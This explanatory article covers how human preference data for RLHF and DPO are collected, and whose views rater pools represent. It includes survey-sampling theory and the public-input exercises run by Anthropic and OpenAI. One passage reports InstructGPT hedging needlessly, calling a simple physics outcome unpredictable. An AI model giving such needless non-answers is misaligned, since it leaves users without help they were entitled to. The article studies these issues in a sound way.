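# Representativeness and bias in human preference data for aligning language models

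## How preference data are made and what "representative" means

Preference data record which of several answers from a language model a person preferred, or how highly they scored each one. Developers use these data to shape a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Pre-training alone produces a model that continues documents, and a second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Most post-training methods use human feedback in some form, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

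Preference data often come from a small number of raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers. Peking University hired 28 to build its dataset PKU-SafeRLHF (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). The models that learn from such data serve people who differ about politics, manners, religion and what counts as a helpful reply. So it matters whose choices a dataset holds, what the raters were choosing between, and whether the setting resembled the one where people use the model.

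### One comparison, from prompt to model

Suppose someone types "I'm struggling with a loss" into a chatbot. One answer offers a prayer and the hope of reunion in heaven. Another explains that grief comes in waves and suggests calling a friend. Which is better depends a good deal on who is grieving, and neither is wrong in the way an answer to a sum can be.

The standard way to train a model on judgements about such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is its best-known early description and explains how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out models on OpenAI's Playground web page. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For each prompt in the next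 batch, the models produced four to nine answers, and a contractor ranked them by following written instructions. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons.

The training step receives each comparison as a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. If the contractor chose the secular reply to the grieving user's message over the religious one, the triple contains that message, the secular reply as preferred and the religious reply as rejected. It doesn't record the contractor's religion or how close the choice was.

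A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give $y_1$ a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities roughly match how often raters preferred each answer.

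In the last step the language model practises. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (with adjustable parameters $\theta$), and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart in the probabilities they give to answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

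Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now known as DPO. The model that maximises the expression above has a known form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Read backwards, this means that the score of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Call the part with the logarithm $s_\theta(x,y)$. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly, with no separate reward model:

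$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, a_i) - s_\theta(x_i, b_i)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of triples in the dataset. In triple $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ is the preferred answer and $b_i$ is the other answer. In $s_\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen copy. Minimising the loss makes preferred answers more likely and the other answers less likely. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect.

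### The missing rater

Neither formula includes a variable for who made the choice. Suppose 100 people compare the two replies to the grieving user, and 70 pick the secular one. The best-fitting scores put the secular reply ahead by $\log(70/30)$, about 0.85 points. The scores would be the same whether all 100 people were undecided and each had a 70% chance of picking the secular reply, or 70 were firmly secular and 30 were devout.

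The practice step can then make the split much more lopsided. If both replies were equally likely at the start, the ideal trained model gives the secular one by odds of $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$ to one. These odds match the raters' 7 to 3 split when $\beta = 1$, but rise to about 4,800 to one when $\beta = 0.1$. The model then almost never gives the religious reply, even though 30% of the raters preferred it.

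The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who the raters are. This omission is harmless under the usual interpretation, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out. In that interpretation, each choice comes from a rater drawn at random from the population, and raters' personal leanings are independent random noise around a true score. But the same formula can be fitted to choices from 40 contractors who aren't a random sample, and the output won't show that they aren't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes "no annotator effects" in its list of Bradley–Terry assumptions and adds that practice often violates the assumptions on that list.

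Hidden context is anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't recorded in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) deals with it by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that disagreement about an answer is visible. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that a method which averages over the context of each comparison separately can't use the fact that some context, such as a rater's religious devotion, stays the same across all their comparisons. Pairwise comparisons may also provide too little information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two answers can't reveal which types of rater a pool contains, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

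By convention, the Bradley–Terry formula leaves out individual raters, but developers could include them if they recorded who rated what. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgements on mental-health tasks, uses a version with extra parameters for each rater.

### Four things that can be unrepresentative

Representativeness depends on all four parts of a comparison: the person, the prompt, the candidate answers, and the instructions or interface. Any of these can fail to represent what the developers want it to represent. Ouyang and colleagues discuss this unusually frankly in a section of their paper titled "Who are we aligning to?"

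InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the team selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. Two raters still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To test whether the model had merely learned this group's quirks, the team hired a second group that supplied no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. These results suggest that the preference for InstructGPT was not peculiar to the raters who trained it, but they are much weaker evidence about people in general, since the second group came from the same hiring firms and the related test only divided up the original raters.

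The prompts were also skewed. Over 96% of the data was in English, and for most of the project customers got access to OpenAI's models through a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts and chat only 8.4%, so a message like the grieving user's would have been rare. The contractors also had to guess what the writer meant, because they couldn't see the context the prompt came from. "A loss" might refer to a parent, a job or a pregnancy.

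Candidate answers limit what any rater can express. If the model offers two secular replies to the grieving user, a devout rater can only pick the less unsatisfying one, and the dataset will record a vote for a secular reply. Recruiting more devout raters would not help with that comparison.

The instructions given to raters also affect the data. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When it was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Wording can also change which question raters are answering. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, compares prompts such as "Which best fits company policy?" with prompts about what most people would think, and ties them to different reasons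 for consulting raters. A devout rater in a mostly secular country might choose the religious reply when asked for their own preference, the secular one when asked what most people would find comforting, and whichever seems safer when asked about company policy.

### Terms from survey research

Pollsters have worried about the "person" part for more than a century, and many of their terms apply here. *Evaluating Survey Quality in Today's Complex Environment* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2016), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets them out. The target population is the group that a sample should represent, such as all adults in a country who use a chatbot. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw people, such as the registered workers on a crowdwork site. A coverage gap is the part of the target population missing from the frame,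 such as chatbot users who have never heard of the site. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part. The volunteer project OpenAssistant shows how much this can skew a sample. It gathered data from over 13,000 people in 35 languages, but 89.1% of its raters identified as male, with a median age of 26, according to Ziems and colleagues.

Researchers commonly try to correct unrepresentative samples with quotas or weighting. A quota sets in advance how many people of each kind to recruit, for instance half women. Weighting comes after recruitment and counts some people more than others so that the totals match the target population. Both rely on characteristics the researcher already knows, usually demographic ones, which Baker and colleagues call a key weakness. In their example, people who distrust requests for personal information tend not to join online panels,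 so a panel can match the census on age and sex and still misrepresent attitudes to privacy. Something similar could easily happen with grief and religion if the older women who take up online piecework are less devout than other women their age.

Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, are more pessimistic still about panels that anyone can join. Quotas draw only from people who chose to join, and weighting cannot make up for the absence of people who had no chance of being included. Panel members also have a reason to misdescribe themselves, because fitting more categories brings more paid surveys. In one study, more than 5% of respondents reported having a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. A dataset can therefore appear to fill its quotas when it has not. Random selection can also produce an unrepresentative sample, because the people selected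 can decline. In one high-quality random-contact poll, the share of postgraduates was 12 percentage points above the true figure.

Most rater pools are convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit. An AAPOR task force advised researchers using open online panels to avoid claims of "representativeness" altogether, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*.

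### Representative of what?

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word through more than a century of use and concluded that it "can rarely stand alone". In work on preference data it has at least three meanings.

"Representative" often means demographically matched. If 2% of a country's adults are Muslim, a pool of 100 raters should include two Muslims. The statistician Anders Kiaer had a similar idea in the 1890s when he proposed samples that would be an "approximate miniature" of the nation. No sample can match the nation in every respect, so someone has to decide which attributes count. Those decisions can go badly wrong. *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, gave many readers a picture of typical American life but left the town's Black residents out of its results.

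"Representative" can also mean that a pool covers the range of views, though Coyne prefers the word "diverse" for this. Two Muslim raters can't show how Muslims differ about what to say to the bereaved, so a developer who cares about coverage might recruit twenty. The share of Muslims in the pool would then no longer match their share of the country's population.

The third meaning is a match with the model's real users and what they use it for. If the people who tell a chatbot about a loss are mostly young, a pool that mirrors the national census is the wrong pool for that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that uses matter. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and these did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a version trained on answers written by their contractors. One reason they give is that classification and question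 answering, which the public collections favour, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. The contractors' version had some advantage because it had learned from the same kinds of prompts that the team used for testing, but that is more or less the benefit one would expect from matching the data to the model's uses.

These aims can pull against one another, so a claim that a dataset is representative needs to name the population and the attributes.

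### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" is just as ambiguous. Survey researchers use it to mean a skewed sample, as when the pool has fewer believers than the target population and the religious reply therefore loses more often than it should. People who build reward models often mean that an irrelevant feature sways the raters. The secular reply might win because it is longer or has tidier formatting, and the reward model would then learn to score longer or tidier replies higher on all topics. Whether a feature is irrelevant is also a judgement, since someone in mourning may have good reason to want a short reply. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice against a group, as when a model answers a Hindu mourner with clichés about reincarnation. Ziems and colleagues sort the resulting harms into demeaning or distorted portrayals, unequal access to things like jobs and credit, and worse service for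 some users.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. A perfectly representative sample of a prejudiced country will still produce prejudiced ratings, and religious and secular raters alike may favor tidy formatting. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, for example, but InstructGPT was no less biased on two standard tests for stereotypes.

### Where human ratings still matter in 2026

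RLHF no longer dominates post-training as it did when ChatGPT came out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; version dated November 2026) describes it as one component among several. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer matches a known solution. Preference training mostly handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

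Developers are also handing some of the judging to language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, in which a language model grades an answer against a list of written criteria and the grades add up to a reward. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers by a set of written principles. In such systems, the human preferences come from the people who write the rubric or principles, who may be an even smaller group than a rater pool.

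That leaves the questions with no checkable answer, including the message about a loss and requests for fiction. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes writing as inherently subjective and points to a dataset of 43,827 human preferences between pieces of creative writing, collected from Reddit, as a foundation for reward models in that field. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much the leading companies still use human ratings, or whose ratings they use. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier models. It does not list how many people rated answers or where they live.

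## Three reasons for asking raters, and whom each would ask

A developer has to decide what the ratings are for before it can decide whom to recruit. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases that its staff have no time to decide. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a model behaves, which gives the developer reason to follow them even when it disagrees.

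### One harm rating, four jobs

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have type 2 diabetes and plan to fast during Ramadan, and asks how to do it. The chatbot gives a plan covering meals, blood-sugar checks and when to break the fast. A rater must then judge whether the answer is harmful. Under Coyne's distinction, this task becomes four different jobs, because evidence about facts and evidence about opinions call for different raters.

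| Purpose of the rating | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | Is agreement between raters a good check? | How to combine disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | "Does this answer break our policy on medical advice?" | Yes, and so is agreement with the developer's own labels | One verdict, with dissent treated as error |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know about diabetes and fasting | "Given what you know, could this answer injure the user?" | Yes | Usually one verdict, such as the majority's |
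| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of that community | "Would most people in your community find this answer irresponsible?" | No | Keep the shares, such as 60% to 40% |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | "Should the chatbot be allowed to give this answer?" | No | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

Agreement among raters is a useful check only when a question has a single right answer. If the public splits 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should help with a risky fast, a pool of raters who all agree is a sign of bad recruiting. A developer that drops raters for disagreeing with the rest would lose the differences of opinion it set out to measure.

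A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gives a reason for majority voting on factual questions. If eleven raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 8% of the time, and adding more such raters makes it less accurate. The theorem doesn't apply to a community's views, because the 40% who object to the fasting plan aren't mistaken about their own objection.

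If the reason for asking raters is their authority, the question is instead one of fairness. People who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others. Muslim raters who make up 2% of a pool could lose every vote about fasting. Coyne accepts that a developer might be justified in weighting groups for this sort of reason.

The same raters can't always serve two of these purposes. Raters whom a company picked for agreeing with it have no independent standing to represent the public. It is easier for one group to provide both evidence and authority. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect partly because they tend to be right and partly because a lottery chose the jurors.

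Developers often leave the purpose unclear. The InstructGPT team said it was aligning the model to its own preferences, which is extension, but it told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without telling them by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree, since some may be guessing at company policy while others give their own opinion. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes this as evidence, though the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which brought in some of the researchers' own judgement.

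### Experts or the public

There is a good case against demographic representativeness as a general aim. A pool of 100 people matched to the census would probably include no diabetes specialist, and most of its members would be guessing about the medical risk. Code is similar, since whether a program crashes is a matter of fact.

But expertise answers only part of the question. A specialist can say how likely the fast is to cause dangerously low blood sugar. Medical training doesn't settle how much risk a person may take for a religious duty, or whether a chatbot should help them take it. Muslims with diabetes who have fasted may also know of hazards that their doctors have missed. Coyne makes this point through standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know. This argument supports recruiting a wide range of raters rather than a proportional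 sample.

A developer may also want raters to apply its written rules the same way every time. This makes the model's behaviour more predictable for users and keeps responsibility for bad answers clearly with the company. When extension is the goal, Coyne calls worries about an unrepresentative pool "simply misplaced", and adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their own products talk. This is right about the raters, but the same worry applies to whoever wrote the rules. If a few employees wrote them, raters who apply them consistently will spread those employees' views more efficiently.

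The most serious worry is that popular preferences can be mistaken, or hostile to minorities. Most raters will never need advice on fasting with diabetes, and if enough of them dislike the practice, they may vote the answer down. Popular views also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI assistants learn their users' values and also pull users back towards those learned values. When that pull stays fixed, people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. This is a simplified model of personal assistants, so it is only suggestive about rater pools, but ratings also record what people thought when they were asked.

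But developers and experts have prejudices too, and leaving the decision to them excludes some of the people most likely to notice those prejudices. The public's authority can also be limited. Coyne requires a rater's view of harm to be at least reasonable, and the rule for combining votes can give minorities some protection. The objections seem to rule out representativeness as a goal for every rating, but not for contested questions that no expertise can settle.

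### Splitting the task

Coyne proposes breaking rating into parts and giving each part to suitable people. The company would decide whether its model should sound excited or neutral. People with relevant knowledge would check a medication dose. A sample of the community would judge whether it is offensive to reproduce words from popular songs. A representative public would decide whether the model should take a stance on political controversies. For the fasting answer, doctors would check the medical claims, Muslims with a range of practices would judge whether it was respectful, and a sample of the public would decide whether chatbots should help with this kind of risk at all.

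This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to combine the parts, for example when doctors rate the plan slightly unsafe but the public wants the chatbot to offer it. Coyne leaves this open, but points out that a single overall score has the same problem and hides the weighting.

Sorting questions by who should answer them is hard. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but leaves the choice of whether to state it to the public, because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A developer could just as easily treat the choice as a matter of factual accuracy and send it to experts. Whoever sorts the questions therefore has a good deal of power over the result.

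### Anthropic's public constitution

Two companies have asked the public directly. Anthropic's experiment used Constitutional AI with principles from the public instead of its own staff. Its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles are easier for the public to shape and understand than traditional training methods.

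Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilot participants without that background had submitted off-topic statements. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening questions, reproduced in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, were much stricter than asking whether someone had heard of ChatGPT. They admitted only people who had both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

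Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They started with 21 example statements from the organisers and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that training could not implement, which left 275 statements.

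To choose among these, the researchers sorted voters into two groups by voting pattern and calculated a "group-aware consensus" for each statement $s$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score multiplies the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees. Suppose the larger group contains 80% of voters. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 90% approval overall but scores only 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement passes, even though the first has more support overall. The rule protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but not a demographic minority whose members are scattered across both groups.

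Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off for a practical reason, to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. The rule also excluded the most divisive statements, including one that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should do the reverse. They acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

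About half the concepts in the finished constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though Anthropic calls the margin small. The accounts conflict on whether people found the two models equally harmless. Anthropic reports no significant difference, while Huang and colleagues report a barely significant one. They label the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model people found less harmful.

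The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were also two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. The researchers had no direct test of how well either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles had little bearing on those prompts. When Anthropic published these results, Claude still relied on a constitution that the company's employees had curated.

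### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI asked people about answers instead of principles, and used the results to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI picked the prompts. To widen the choice of answers, it generated three of the four to reflect different opinions about how best to respond.

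A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from OpenAI's earlier training of the model on human preference data rather than from the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and a model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and one adopted change clarified this rule. The new wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, allows such content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.

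OpenAI did not adopt two proposals with considerable support, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they are sent. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work. Less than two months later, the company announced that it would allow erotica for adult users and was criticised for it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). It is hard to credit the survey with this decision, because OpenAI was already inclined to allow erotica.

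The company followed up with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which reports the reasons behind the original participants' preferences. Participants had rated possible criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could write their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts, and some conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

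Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about 75% of pairs. This gap is unsurprising when people disagree, since an average can be easier to predict than any one person's choice. They offer the dataset as a way to diagnose how models behave, not as a new set of rules.

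### Who sets the questions, and who is the public?

One objection to such exercises is that the company still picks the questions and can ignore the answers. OpenAI chose the prompts, reviewed the proposals internally and did not check the final versions with participants. It also says it is less likely to change a rule the higher the rule stands in its hierarchy. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements and so influence how the chatbot answered, but not who could use it. The moderators removed a statement that would have kept people with criminal records from using AI, partly because it concerned the product rather than values.

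Overruling participants is sometimes defensible. OpenAI's raters judged single answers and had no reason to think about what would happen if campaigns sent millions of tailored messages. But the company could have explained that risk to them and asked again. Unless a company makes some commitment to accept the result, it learns about public opinion without giving the public any authority. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises deference to the public while keeping control, so that blame for harmful answers seems to shift away from it. That charge is harder to make against OpenAI because it was open about its internal review. Anthropic gave the public more control, but only over research models, while OpenAI consulted people about the rules for its actual products and kept the final decision.

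It is also unclear who should count as the public. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) reports on a UC Berkeley workshop that considered several candidates. One is a product's users, whose conversations and online posts show what happens in real use but leave out everyone else. Another is the people who take part in studies and polls. Researchers can ask them more detailed questions, but academic studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The workshop's participants weren't sure how this affects who signs up. A third is anyone who wants to report a problem. The choice can reverse the result. One speaker presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

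Even when the population is well chosen, an overall figure can hide the views of the people who matter most for a given question. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, one 80% in favour of something and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. For the fasting plan, the population could be US adults, the chatbot's users or Muslims with diabetes, and a pool that represents either of the first two might contain hardly anyone who would follow the plan.

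## Theory: what more data, weighting and pooling can correct

Even after a developer has decided whose preferences should count, its ratings come only from the people it manages to recruit. It can collect more ratings, give some raters more weight than others, or pool everyone's choices and hope that the differences average out. Much of what these remedies can do can be worked out with arithmetic, and the rest depends on assumptions about how people choose between answers.

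### More ratings from the same pool

Take the grieving user again, with one secular and one religious reply. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are secular (group A) and half are religious (group B), and that 70% of group A prefer the secular reply but only 20% of group B do. Across all users, 45% prefer it:

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$$

Now suppose that 80% of the raters come from group A, perhaps because the crowdwork site attracts that sort of person. The majority changes sides:

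$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

More ratings from this pool shrink the margin of error but don't correct the bias. The 95% margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 ratings and about 0.3 with 100,000. The estimate converges on 60%, and the true figure is far outside the margin in both cases. A random sample of 11 users would typically miss the true figure by about 15 points, about the same error as an unlimited number of raters from this pool would give.

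Training then amplifies the mistake. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same starting point as before, the ideal model trained on the pool's choices favours the secular reply by odds of about 58 to one, whereas one trained on the population's choices would favour the religious reply by about 7 to one.

Volume does help when the sampling is random. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats a preference dataset as a collection of single opinions, each from a random person about a random issue. For issues with two possible outcomes, the number of opinions $|S|$ should be at least

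$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, V \left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With that many opinions, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every policy the developer might choose is as popular in the sample as in the population, to within $\epsilon$. $V$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the set of possible policies is, and $c$ is a constant. A more flexible model can fit the quirks of a small sample more closely, so it needs more data. Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than four times as many opinions.

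The guarantee depends on random draws of both people and issues. With the skewed pool, $\epsilon$ would shrink around the wrong answer.

### Weighting the raters in hand

Weighting can correct the figure if the developer knows each rater's group and the groups' true shares. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Group A gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and group B gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and the weighted share for the secular reply comes out right:

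$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$$

In DPO or reward modelling, the developer would multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the rater's weight. Standard datasets leave out who the rater was, so whoever collects the data has to plan for weighting beforehand.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because each rater in group B now counts four times as much as one in group A, and so do that rater's slips and oddities. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. For 1,000 ratings with weights $w_i$, it is

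$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

This rule of thumb assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers, and the real loss can be smaller when the groups disagree as sharply as these do. Even so, 640 ratings centred on the right figure are much better than 1,000 centred on the wrong one. The loss grows steeply as a group gets scarcer. If group B supplied only 2% of the ratings, the effective sample size would fall to 78. If it supplied none, weighting could not correct for its absence.

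Weighting also assumes that the raters in each group resemble the group's absent members. Suppose that religious people who take up online piecework are more likely than other religious people to prefer the religious reply, and that 40% of all religious users prefer the secular one, rather than the 20% found among the raters. The true population figure is then 55%. The weighted estimate of 45% is 10 points off, while the unweighted 60% is only 5 points off. Weighting can therefore make an estimate worse, and the developer could not detect this from the ratings without outside evidence about the people it failed to recruit.

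### Many ratings from few people

Dataset size is usually reported as the number of comparisons, which can be thousands of times the number of raters. One person's choices tend to resemble each other. For example, a rater who likes brief answers will tend to choose them repeatedly, so more ratings from that person add less information than ratings from someone new.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each rater supplies $m$ ratings, it is

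$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much more alike two ratings from the same person are than two from different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each person's ratings are all the same. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

Suppose 115 raters make 169,352 comparisons, or about 1,473 each, and $\rho$ is 0.05. The design effect is then about 75, so for estimating an average view the comparisons are worth about 2,270 independent ones. More comparisons from the same raters would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed $115/0.05 = 2{,}300$. If every rater had stopped after 100 comparisons, the data would still have been worth about 1,930 independent comparisons, so the other 158,000 add only about 340.

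The value of $\rho$ here is assumed and would differ between questions. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the ceiling would be 575. The losses from weighting and from repeated ratings roughly multiply, so weights like those above would cut the 2,270 to about 1,450.

The extra comparisons are still useful because a reward model has to learn about thousands of topics, and 169,352 comparisons cover many more of them than 2,270 could. But they can't show what anyone other than those 115 people would have chosen.

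### What pooling does to disagreement

Even in a perfect sample, raters disagree, and a single reward model has to turn their disagreement into one score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows how it does this when unrecorded differences between raters, or other hidden context, affect their choices. Given unlimited comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the alternatives. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry formula get this rule without deliberately choosing it.

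Adding a candidate answer can change which reply wins a Borda count, even if no rater changes their mind about the original replies. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a secular reply to a religious one, and that the developer adds a third candidate, a clumsily written prayer. The 60% rank the secular reply first, the good prayer second and the clumsy prayer last. The other 40% rank the good prayer first, the clumsy prayer second and the secular reply last. The secular reply gets 60% against each rival, so its Borda count is 60%. The good prayer gets 40% against the secular reply and 100% against the clumsy prayer, an average of 70%, so it wins even though most raters prefer the secular reply.

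Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the secular 60% falsely ranked the clumsy prayer above the good one, the good prayer's count would drop to 40% and their favourite would win. *Distributional Preference Learning* points out this incentive to misreport, which is well known in the study of elections. The incentive probably matters little when the raters are paid contractors, but more when a company learns from users who care about the outcome.

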